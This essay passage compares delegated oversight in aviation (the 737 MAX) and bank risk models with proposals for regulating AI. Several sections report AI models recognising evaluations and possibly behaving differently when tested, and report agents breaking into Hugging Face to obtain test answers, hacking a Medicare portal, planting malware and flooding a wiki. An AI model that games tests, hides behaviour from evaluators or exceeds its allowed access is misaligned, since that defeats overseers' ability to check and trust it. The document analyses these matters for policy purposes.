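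Hiring from the companies can also make an agency's independence look doubtful. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

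CAISI's expertise has also had little influence. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable in June, but that its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. FAA engineers had a similar problem when their managers sided with Boeing.

Governments rely on AI developers because the developers know more, and this is the only one of the critics' three claims about delegation that clearly applies to AI. The knowledge gap may well widen too, but mainly because developers can spend much more on people and computing. The claim that regulators lose their skills by handing over the work does not describe these agencies, whose staff learn by testing models themselves. That could change if governments responded to the rising cost of testing by having officials read the developers' system cards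 instead.

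## How errors in a company's tests come to light

A regulator that can't repeat a company's tests can still compare their results with what happens later. This works well when outcomes come quickly and in large numbers, as they do on a bank's trading desk. It is slower for loans, which can take years to go bad, and for airliners, which may fly safely for months before a design flaw causes a crash. AI tests pose a further problem, because the results can depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

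### A year of trading days

Each day, a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. By the next evening, the bank knows whether its loss exceeded the forecast. Supervisors call this check backtesting, and they call a day when the loss exceeds the forecast an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

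Under the Basel rules, a bank with up to four exceptions faces no penalty. If it has five to nine, its supervisor raises the multiplier on its VaR. At ten, the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong and the multiplier reaches its maximum. Under the original rules, the multiplier rose from three to four, so a bank with a steady one-day VaR of 10 million and ten exceptions would have needed about 126 million of capital instead of 95 million. The current multipliers are lower, from 1.5 to 2.

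The Basel Committee chose five and ten by calculating how often accurate and inaccurate models would reach them. The table uses the figures in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which were calculated on the assumption that each day is independent of the others.

| Days on which losses really stay within the forecast | Chance of 0–4 exceptions | Chance of 5–9 | Chance of 10 or more |
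|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model reaches five exceptions in about 11% of years, so some honest banks would be penalized through bad luck. A model that is only 98% accurate has fewer than five in about 44% of years. If trading results followed a bell curve, that model would understate VaR by about 12%, so a bank could underreport its risk by that much and still have a good chance of avoiding a penalty.

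A cutoff of seven would reduce false alarms to 1.4%, but 76% of models with only 98% coverage would go undetected. The committee concluded that no single cutoff works, so it created the middle zone, where supervisors should ask the bank for more information before they act.

Customer fees can also distort backtesting by offsetting trading losses and hiding a bad forecast. Banks must therefore run the comparison twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had with the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the higher count of exceptions applies.

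### Sixteen banks and their exceptions

Exceptions also let outsiders test whether banks understate their trading risk on purpose. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013, for a total of 497 quarterly observations. Counting exceptions has an advantage over comparing risk levels, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR and still have exceptions on only one day in a hundred. Extra exceptions mean that the forecast was too low.

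A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct model should average 0.63 exceptions. The banks averaged 0.54, which is close to that. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, the bank had about 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of more than twice the average. The estimate compares each bank with its own record and allows for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

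Begley and colleagues used the penalty rules to address the objection that banks caught out by the financial crisis may have had both poor models and falling capital. A bank with four exceptions in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five already faces much of the extra scrutiny. The quality of a bank's model shouldn't change suddenly between four and five exceptions. Yet banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. Some of that gap may come from bad days arriving in runs, but it is hard to explain all of it that way. Banks with little capital also reported VaR that followed past market swings less closely, which suggests they were using their freedom in estimating volatility.

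The penalties came too late to deter this, since a few months' delay may be very valuable to a troubled bank during a crisis.

The yearly pattern is more worrying than the average. From 2002 to 2006 the banks had 0.09 exceptions a quarter, or about one every three years, when correct models would have produced seven or eight in three years. After those five years of excellent backtests, which had given supervisors no warning, the rate rose to 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009. That is about six a year, enough to put the average bank in the penalty zone.

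Banks usually estimate volatility from the last one to three years of prices, so in 2007 most of their models had probably learned from the same calm markets. A supervisor who compared the banks with each other would have been reassured to find that they agreed. McNamara and colleagues report that the Basel Committee considered some diversity in banks' models desirable because identical models could make the financial system less stable. The committee also worried that too much variation would make capital ratios less credible, and supervisors can't fully address both concerns.

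### One result a year

Lenders get much weaker feedback, because each borrower provides only one result a year. Suppose a bank assigns a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% to borrowers whose true PD is 1%. In a grade with 200 borrowers, it expects one default a year but gets two on average. A supervisor who accepts at most a 5% risk of accusing an honest bank must wait for a year with at least four defaults, which this bank will have only about 14% of the time.

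Even that calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. In practice, recessions push many companies into default together, and one bad year tends to follow another. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), a paper by European Banking Authority staff, measured how much this matters using 45 EU banks' PDs for small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. The standard test, which assumes independence, flagged PDs as too low on 16.7% of the lending. Allowing for defaults that cluster and persist reduced the figure to about 3%.

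The lower figure is more realistic, but it depends on an assumption about how strongly defaults move together. A supervisor who assumes too strong a link will blame bad luck for the errors of bad models. A few defaults can also decide the result. One grade, with 9,493 borrowers and about €29 billion of loans, failed the test with 166 defaults but would have passed with 162.

On average, the banks' estimated default probabilities were about 1.5 times the default rates that followed, so they looked cautious, unlike those in the German data from 2008 to 2012. Better supervision may be part of the reason. But government support for borrowers during the pandemic probably also kept defaults down, and the trading models had looked cautious before 2007 too.

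### After the first crash

A plane crash is hard to hide, and investigators publish their findings. But this evidence comes only after people have died, and regulators still have to interpret it correctly.

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. According to the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life, with over 2,900 deaths. The FAA assumed that airlines would eventually fly 4,800 of the aircraft over about 30 years, so the estimate works out at one crash every two years. It already took into account the emergency directive that the FAA had issued after the crash to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser.

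The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying because it saw the directive as a stopgap until Boeing changed the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Its own estimates may have made waiting look safe, since fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years would mean roughly a 2% chance of a crash among the few hundred MAXs in service before July. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs.

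The estimate's weak point was its assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly to a false activation. A crash required both a false activation and a crew that failed to stop it, so the estimated number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of pilots assumed to respond wrongly. If that share were one in ten, the same method would give about 150 crashes. The FAA had apparently still not heard about the Boeing test pilot's slow response in the simulator.

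Much the same assumption about pilots had produced the original "major" rating. The Lion Air crash was evidence against this assumption, but the FAA still relied on it when interpreting the crash. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the House staff that the reliance on a single sensor had not raised serious red flags for him, because the design counted on pilots to step in. In February 2019, less than a month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air accident to committee leaders as a "one-off".

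Between the crashes, Boeing and the FAA also reviewed the certification. Boeing acknowledged that its engineers had not analysed a false reading from one sensor in their study of failures, and that a hazard assessment still described the weaker version of MCAS. It concluded that neither broke any rule, and the FAA agreed in a draft review. Both reviews checked whether Boeing had followed the process, so neither could find that the process itself was at fault.

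Still, the FAA grounded the fleet within three days of the second crash, and the earlier estimate later became public. A second accident makes it hard for an aviation regulator to keep relying on a poor estimate it made about the first.

### What a thousand clean tests prove

AI developers usually have to judge a model before there is any record of its use, so they depend on tests. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and the model never does anything dangerous. If the model's true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

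As a rule of thumb, when a series of tests produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of tests. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Showing that an aircraft meets the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, would take about three billion failure-free hours. Aircraft makers instead calculate this rate from the failure rates of individual parts, and nobody knows how to do the same for an AI model.

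A developer can do better than this by choosing difficult tests. If a model withstands 1,000 skilled attempts to make it misbehave, it will probably fail less often with ordinary users. But there is no formula for how much less often, and the attempts may all miss the same weakness. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Models that recognise tests

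That last assumption is now doubtful. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study whose team included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to measure how well they could tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that if the model sees one test and one real conversation, it will rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

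These models had been told to look for tests, so the scores don't show how often they notice unprompted. Other evidence suggests that models often do. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of cases in which its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models may also notice a test without mentioning it. In one study, models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but there was no clear sign that they were unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signals of all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from real ones.

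The evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, which is what matters for safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety-related tasks changed. Both findings could be right, since what a model writes about a test may not reliably show whether it has recognised one.

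A test can also make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Some models use information about a test to cheat. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking.

An outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was honest, but it would have left a government relying on the assessment without one. There may be a technical remedy. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers seldom get.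 Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is also becoming less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, when evaluating its Astra model, found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning could reveal.

Aircraft and loans have no close equivalent to an AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Boeing's engineers and the banks' loan officers could skew a result, but an angle-of-attack sensor can't tell a test flight from a scheduled one, and a company doesn't go bankrupt because its bank has finished checking a risk model. The closest case is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. But its engineers did that deliberately, and investigators could hold them responsible. An AI developer can run its tests honestly and report them accurately, yet still be wrong about how the model behaves outside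 them.

### Incidents that developers report themselves

Because tests can mislead, governments need to know how models behave outside them. AI developers have published more about this since July 2026, including accounts of incidents. How those incidents were discovered is as informative as what happened in them.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent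 verification, and Hadfield has long argued for private regulators, so they have a proposal to promote. They concede, however, that Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity.

Outsiders sometimes discover incidents that a developer has not disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept a public history, which they would not have had for an incident on a company's private servers.

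OpenAI then published its own rules for disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. A month later it reported four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical". OpenAI did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases meet its definition.

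The breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows where the time goes. Emails and text messages released in parliament allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct the dates:

- On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
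- By 12 August OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- On 10 September they emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours.
- It took nine days from that email for the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute to hear about it.

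OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). That was a fair criticism of the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and the email was a strange way to tell a government that an AI agent had hacked it. But the longest delay, almost eight weeks, came before OpenAI knew. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. Shortening it would take a requirement to monitor agents as they work, or at least to search the logs regularly.

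The logs help because a developer that keeps them can find a breach weeks later, much as investigators use an aircraft's flight recorder. But the developer has to decide to look, whereas air-crash investigators can start without waiting for the manufacturer.

Incident reports also can't yet be used the way a bank supervisor uses exceptions. The supervisor knows to expect two or three in 250 days, but nobody knows how many incidents to expect from billions of agent runs, or what share of them a search will find. OpenAI published at least ten cases between mid-September and mid-October, but a company that published none might have safer agents or might not have checked. Of the 24 incidents that the catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts probably reflect how much each company publishes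 more than how its models behave, so a regulator that treated them as safety scores would be penalising disclosure.

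## What aviation and banking changed after their failures

Regulators in both industries still rely on the companies they oversee. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains that Congress kept the delegated system for approving aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes but tightened it. Banking regulators kept internal models but limited how far a model can lower a bank's capital requirement. The aviation changes are meant to make companies' findings more reliable, while the main banking change reduces the damage when a bank's estimate is wrong.

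### What manufacturers must now disclose

Parts of the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) describe systems much like MCAS. The maker of an airliner must give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that moves the controls or changes the flight path without a command from the pilots. It must also disclose any handling characteristic that meets the rules only with the help of software. The company must then report any new information or design change that materially alters what it submitted. Boeing had filed no certification document detailing the change that made MCAS about four times stronger.

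A manufacturer that wants to amend an existing type certificate must also list every new or changed system it knows of in a single document at the start. In Boeing's application for the MAX, MCAS had no entry of its own. Flight manuals must now describe any system that acts without pilot input and explain what to do if it does not work as intended.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum beside the price of an airliner. The penalty for individuals may be a stronger deterrent. The FAA must revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf. This could affect technical pilots, who handled Boeing's dealings with the FAA over training.

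### Limits on delegation

The law bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has validated the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* defines a critical feature as one whose failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. Routine tasks are exempt.

This definition leaves a gap. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as major, one level below hazardous, because it expected pilots to respond quickly. An FAA that accepted this rating could have treated MCAS as outside the limit and left the assumption about pilots unchecked, even though the law tells it to check that assumption. The disclosure rules narrow the gap because they cover any system that acts without pilot input, whatever its rating.

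Validating an assumption also requires running the test honestly. Elias reports that majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee investigated the simulator tests the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again. The staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reaction times, and that at least one FAA pilot appeared to have gone along with it. The tests took place after both crashes, when the FAA was under intense scrutiny.

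The FAA now has 30 days to accept or reject each new unit member that a manufacturer proposes. Some companies may let a candidate start work in the meantime, but if the FAA rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made. The FAA can withdraw an approval at any time, and no court can review the withdrawal. It must also assign its own safety advisors to the units at large manufacturers. *Division V*, a summary from Sen. Cantwell's office, describes the approval of unit members and the assignment of advisors as a return to the older system, in which the government chose the manufacturer's engineers and stayed in touch with them.

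The advisors probably matter more than the approvals. If Downer is right that the FAA learns whom to trust through years of technical conversation, a 30-day check of someone's qualifications is a poor substitute. Advisors who talk regularly with unit members could rebuild some of that knowledge, if the FAA has enough of them. The later policy against interfering with unit members also helps, because it protects their right to call the agency.

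Several provisions concern the FAA's own staff. The agency may no longer pay them bonuses for meeting certification schedules. New employees must wait a year before overseeing a manufacturer they used to work for. If a manufacturer appeals a finding, officials can't discuss the case with it privately, and an official who learns of such a conversation must disclose it publicly. House investigators had described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, so these rules address a problem that would exist even if the FAA did all the certification work itself.

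Congress also repealed the FAA's power to certify whole design and production organisations. The FAA had never used this power, which would have further reduced the agency's own role in certification.

### The unfinished parts

Two of the Inspector General's recommendations remain open, one on written procedures for the group that decides on pilot training and the other on updating the changed-product rule.

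The update to the changed product rule has moved slowly. The 2020 law told the FAA to start work on the rule, and an international working group made recommendations in September 2022. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) records that the FAA set up an advisory committee in April 2024, which made 14 recommendations that December and then asked for more time. The committee delivered more than two dozen further recommendations on 8 July 2026, in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Many define terms such as "significant change". The FAA would still have to turn the recommendations into a rule.

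These definitions decide how much of a modified aircraft has to meet current standards. When the committee first proposed a definition of a "product level change", the international working group warned that it could lead to fewer changes counting as significant, and the committee simplified the definition. Another recommendation is that the FAA provide for public notice and comment when it lets a manufacturer skip a current standard because meeting it would be impractical. This would let the public comment on a kind of decision that mattered for the MAX, since Boeing obtained an exception for parts of the modern standard on crew alerts.

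The law also requires a team of experts from the FAA and other agencies, such as NASA and the Air Force, to advise on the certification of new airliners. According to Elias, this requirement applies to applications for a new type certificate. The MAX was certified through an amendment to an existing certificate, so a similar derivative would not get such a team.

The FAA's August 2026 approval of the 737 MAX 7, a smaller version of the MAX, is the best sign that practice has changed in design certification. The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. The review took almost a decade, compared with about five years for the MAX 8. However, the FAA was describing its own work, and few aircraft will attract as much attention, so the review may not be typical.

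Other changes point towards lighter regulation. In June 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed a "deregulatory" update of its airliner standards that would reduce the number of special conditions and exemptions it has to issue. That is reasonable where the FAA writes the same condition for every new aircraft. But writing a special condition also makes FAA engineers think about a novel feature, as they did with the 787's battery, so the proposal's safety will depend on which conditions it removes.

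### Who signs off each new aircraft

The FAA also took back the separate power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019, as the aircraft was being prepared to return to service, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), links the withdrawal to January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air. But the FAA had already been issuing every MAX certificate for years, so that aircraft had passed the government's own final check.

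In September 2025 the FAA began sharing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates with Boeing, each taking alternate weeks. Over the following eight months both produced "comparable production quality findings", according to the FAA (2026), and the agency returned the task to Boeing on 20 July 2026. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that this covers all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had also raised its cap on MAX production from 38 a month to 47.

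Alternating weeks was a sensible design because both sides would have seen any change in the factory's work over the winter, so a trend could not make one look stricter than the other. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that matching the FAA would win back its powers. Its staff therefore had a reason to be unusually careful during the trial, which no longer applied once the trial ended.

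Similar findings are also weak evidence about rare faults. Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft and one in 100 had a dangerous defect. Each would have had about two defective aircraft to find. If Boeing's checks missed half of such defects, Boeing would have found one instead of two, and nobody could tell that difference from luck. Two checks will also agree if neither can detect the fault, as when a panel already hides missing bolts. This is part of the FAA's case for letting Boeing issue certificates again, since the FAA wants its inspectors on the production line, where such faults are visible.

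In a stronger test, FAA inspectors would re-examine, without warning, a random sample of aircraft that Boeing had already cleared. The agency could still do this as part of its audits.

None of this shows whether Boeing can be trusted with design findings, since an aircraft with the original MCAS software would have passed both checks. A similar trial on design would require the FAA and Boeing to judge the same system independently, and it might take years of flying to learn which of them was right.

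### A floor under banks' models

Unlike the FAA, banking regulators could set a minimum for a company's own risk estimate, because a bank's estimate ends up as an amount of money. The Basel Committee included such a minimum, called an output floor, when it completed the post-crisis Basel III reforms in December 2017. A bank's risk-weighted assets, as its models calculate them, may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives.

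Suppose the standard formula gives a bank 100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its models give 60 billion. Without the floor, the 8% requirement would be 4.8 billion. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to 72.5 billion and the requirement to 5.8 billion. If the bank's models gave 80 billion, the floor would change nothing.

The floor therefore limits understatement without detecting it, and it can leave large capital shortfalls in place. In the German loan data, banks' own estimates of default risk implied capital of about 6.5 for an unsecured loan of 100, averaged over the four groups of borrowers. Actual defaults implied about 9.4. The standard formula's usual weight of 100% requires 8, so the floor would be 5.8. A bank with equal amounts in each group would have stayed above the floor despite being about 30% short of capital. The floor works much better for a bank that lends only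 to the apparently safest group, where it would raise the requirement from 1.9 to 5.8, close to the 6.1 that defaults implied.

Many European banks objected that the floor would weaken the incentive to measure risk well. For example, a bank already at the floor might be choosing between two loans of 100 million, one to a safe company that its model weights at 20% and one to a riskier company that it weights at 90%. Before the floor, the loans would have needed 1.6 million and 7.2 million of capital. At the floor, each needs 5.8 million, because only the standard weight counts. The riskier loan pays more interest, so the bank has a reason to prefer it, a flaw that Basel I also had.

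The objection is right about banks at the floor, but the German data are a good reply to its point about measurement. The accurate estimates were the ones that did not yet affect capital requirements. Banks need to know which borrowers will default in order to set interest rates, whatever their supervisors do, and a bank at the floor gains nothing by skewing its estimates. But those German banks were preparing their models for approval and hoped to save capital later. A bank that expected never to benefit might spend less on its models.

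### Risks that banks may no longer model

Basel III removed models where the Basel Committee thought the data could not support them. The clearest case is operational risk, meaning losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. Under Basel II, a bank could set its capital for this risk by modelling the loss it would exceed in only one year in a thousand, although most banks have seen few very large losses. The committee replaced these models with a formula based mainly on a "business indicator", a measure of the bank's size built from its income and expenses. A bank with an indicator of €10 billion needs about €1.5 billion of capital for operational risk before any adjustment for its past losses.

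Banks also lost the right to estimate how much they would recover if a large company or another bank defaulted, though they may still estimate the probability of default. The lowest probability they may use for a company rose from 0.03% to 0.05%.

For trading, the committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, so the size of the worst losses now counts. Each trading desk must now pass its own tests, so a bank can't hide one desk's poor forecasts behind good results elsewhere. A desk that fails has to use the standard formula.

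### The European Central Bank looks inside the models

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, did the more laborious work of examining the models themselves. Its targeted review ran from 2016 to 2021, and its 200 investigations at 65 banks reported more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of 12%, and lowered their core capital ratios by about 0.7 percentage points on average.

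The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models once they had fixed the problems. The corrections raised capital requirements, which fits the evidence that banks' estimates tended to be too low, but this doesn't show how much of the underestimation was deliberate. Supervisors add a margin when they find weak data, so an honest but sloppy bank would also have ended up with a higher requirement.

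A review like this can find errors that the floor misses, including errors at banks well above it. But it is slow, and because banks keep changing their models, many of those reviewed can be out of date after five years.

### Where Basel III stands

The United States had a stricter floor before the Basel Committee agreed on one. Under a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, named after Senator Susan Collins, the largest banks must calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and the standard formula, and meet the minimum on both, which is in effect a floor of 100%. The American formula still gives most corporate loans a weight of 100%, so it keeps much of the crudeness that Greenspan complained about in 1998.

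The Basel Committee asked its members to apply the final rules from 2022, then postponed the date to 2023 because of the pandemic. Most of the big jurisdictions missed the new date.

| | Position in late 2026 | Limit on models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Most rules in force since January 2025; new trading rules put off until January 2027 | Floor of 55%, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Start put off several times, now January 2027; trading models a year later | Floor starts at 60%, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
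| United States | Older rules still apply | Largest banks must meet the standard formula in full |

The EU has also relaxed the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may give an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own model puts the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. This lets the bank's estimates affect the limit that is supposed to guard against them.

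In July 2023, American regulators proposed to stop banks using their own models for credit risk and to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against the proposal, and neither it nor a softer version outlined in September 2024 was adopted. In March 2026, regulators proposed again to drop the credit models, but this time with slightly lower capital requirements overall. Removing the models therefore did not require raising capital, although bankers and politicians had often argued about the two as a single question.

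Regulators also changed their advice on how banks should check their own models. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance asked for "effective challenge", meaning review by people who understand a model, are independent of its builders, and have enough standing to get it changed. The 2026 revision (SR 26-2) gives banks more room to fit their checks to their size and to how much depends on each model. Even the 2011 guidance had limited force. JPMorgan adopted the value-at-risk model that hid its London Whale losses about nine months after the guidance came out.

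## Which repairs could be copied for AI

The FAA could tighten delegation because it already had a certificate to withhold, and bank supervisors could limit banks' models because they already had a standard formula. American officials have neither for AI, so copying a repair usually means creating some of what it depended on. Four repairs could still plausibly be adapted for AI. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes parts of them, although it relies mostly on private verifiers.

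### Safeguards that no test result can reduce

Basel III's output floor limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement. An AI version would list safeguards that every model above a certain size must have, whatever its tests found. These might include protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, monitoring agents while they work, and running hacking tests without internet access. Running the tests that way would probably have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic found in its records.

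This kind of floor works even if nobody can measure the danger accurately. If a model passes its tests because it recognised them, or because the testers had only a week, the developer still has to keep the safeguards on. In the German loan data, the output floor would have had the most effect on the loans that banks rated safest. An AI floor would likewise help most with models that wrongly passed their tests, and much less with a model that needs far more than the minimum safeguards.

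Unlike capital, safeguards don't add up to a sum that a supervisor can compare with a minimum. Good and bad monitoring would both satisfy a rule that requires "monitoring", so someone would still have to judge quality. The size limit is also a problem because it is usually set in computing power, which developers can't easily dispute, but better training methods can produce the same abilities with less of it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that officials could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it.

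The bill does tell officials to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and to review them every year. These requirements could hold developers to a meaningful minimum standard. But they mostly have to cover things a developer must explain, such as how it identifies its risk thresholds, so officials could also comply by just listing topics for developers to address.

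### Repeating a sample of the tests

The FAA compared its inspections with Boeing's by having the two alternate weeks over hundreds of aircraft. A developer releases only a few major models a year, so officials would have to sample tests instead of models. After a developer files its results, CAISI could pick some tests at random and rerun them on the same version of the model.

A small sample could catch widespread misreporting. If a developer ran 1,000 tests and misreported 50 of them, officials who reran 20 at random would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of the 50. With 100 reruns, the chance would be over 99%. Because the developer wouldn't know which tests officials would choose, it couldn't take extra care over them, as Boeing could in the weeks when it issued certificates itself.

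However, models don't always respond the same way twice, so officials would have to repeat each test several times before calling a result wrong. Long tests of autonomous agents would also strain CAISI's small budget. Rerunning a test also reproduces its flaws. A model that recognised the test the first time will probably recognise it again, and reruns won't reveal dangers that the developer never tested for.

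Under the bill, officials could at any time order an extra assessment of the largest developers to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But a private verifier would carry it out, and the clause doesn't require a different verifier from the one that made those findings.

### One model, several testers

Regulators once asked banks to assess the same imaginary trading portfolios, and the banks' answers differed by a factor of more than two. Because the portfolios were identical, the differences came from the banks' methods. Giving every AI developer the same test tasks would not isolate methods in this way, because each developer would be testing its own model. Scores would depend both on how capable each model is and on how hard each company tried to bring out its abilities.

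A closer copy would have officials give every developer the same open model and ask each to test how dangerous it is. If one company's testers got it to complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks and another's got it to complete 60%, the gap would come from the testing. Officials would then know to doubt the first company's reassuring results about its own models.

Having developers all test the same open model would measure their skill more than their honesty, because a developer gains nothing by understating the danger of somebody else's model. It might prefer to overstate the danger, since open models compete with its products. Officials could partly address this by requiring each developer to test its own models at least as thoroughly as the shared one. Open models are also some months behind the best closed ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a stronger model.

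Identical tasks would still help officials compare models, but they become less useful once developers have seen them and can train on them. Keeping the tasks secret, as the White House does with its hacking test, stops outsiders from checking the results. Good methods are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to one proposed federal framework because its comparable reports and outside audits relied on methods that don't yet exist. King wants CAISI to supply shared methods. An earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the agency, more than six times its present budget.

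### Findings a developer may never make for itself

Since 2020 the FAA has had to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it can delegate findings on critical design features. The government could similarly decide for itself whether a borderline AI model falls below a capability threshold, whether a modified model needs new tests, and whether a model that behaved well in tests will behave well in use. The last decision depends on an assumption about the model, much as the rating of MCAS depended on an assumption about pilots. An outsider with access to the model's internal signals could at least check whether it had recognised that it was being tested.

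But the American government can't take back this decision for AI because it has never held it. Congress would first have to give an official the power to make the finding and specify what happens when it is unfavorable. Developers also release new models every few months, so an agency as small as CAISI would either delay releases or approve whatever they submitted.

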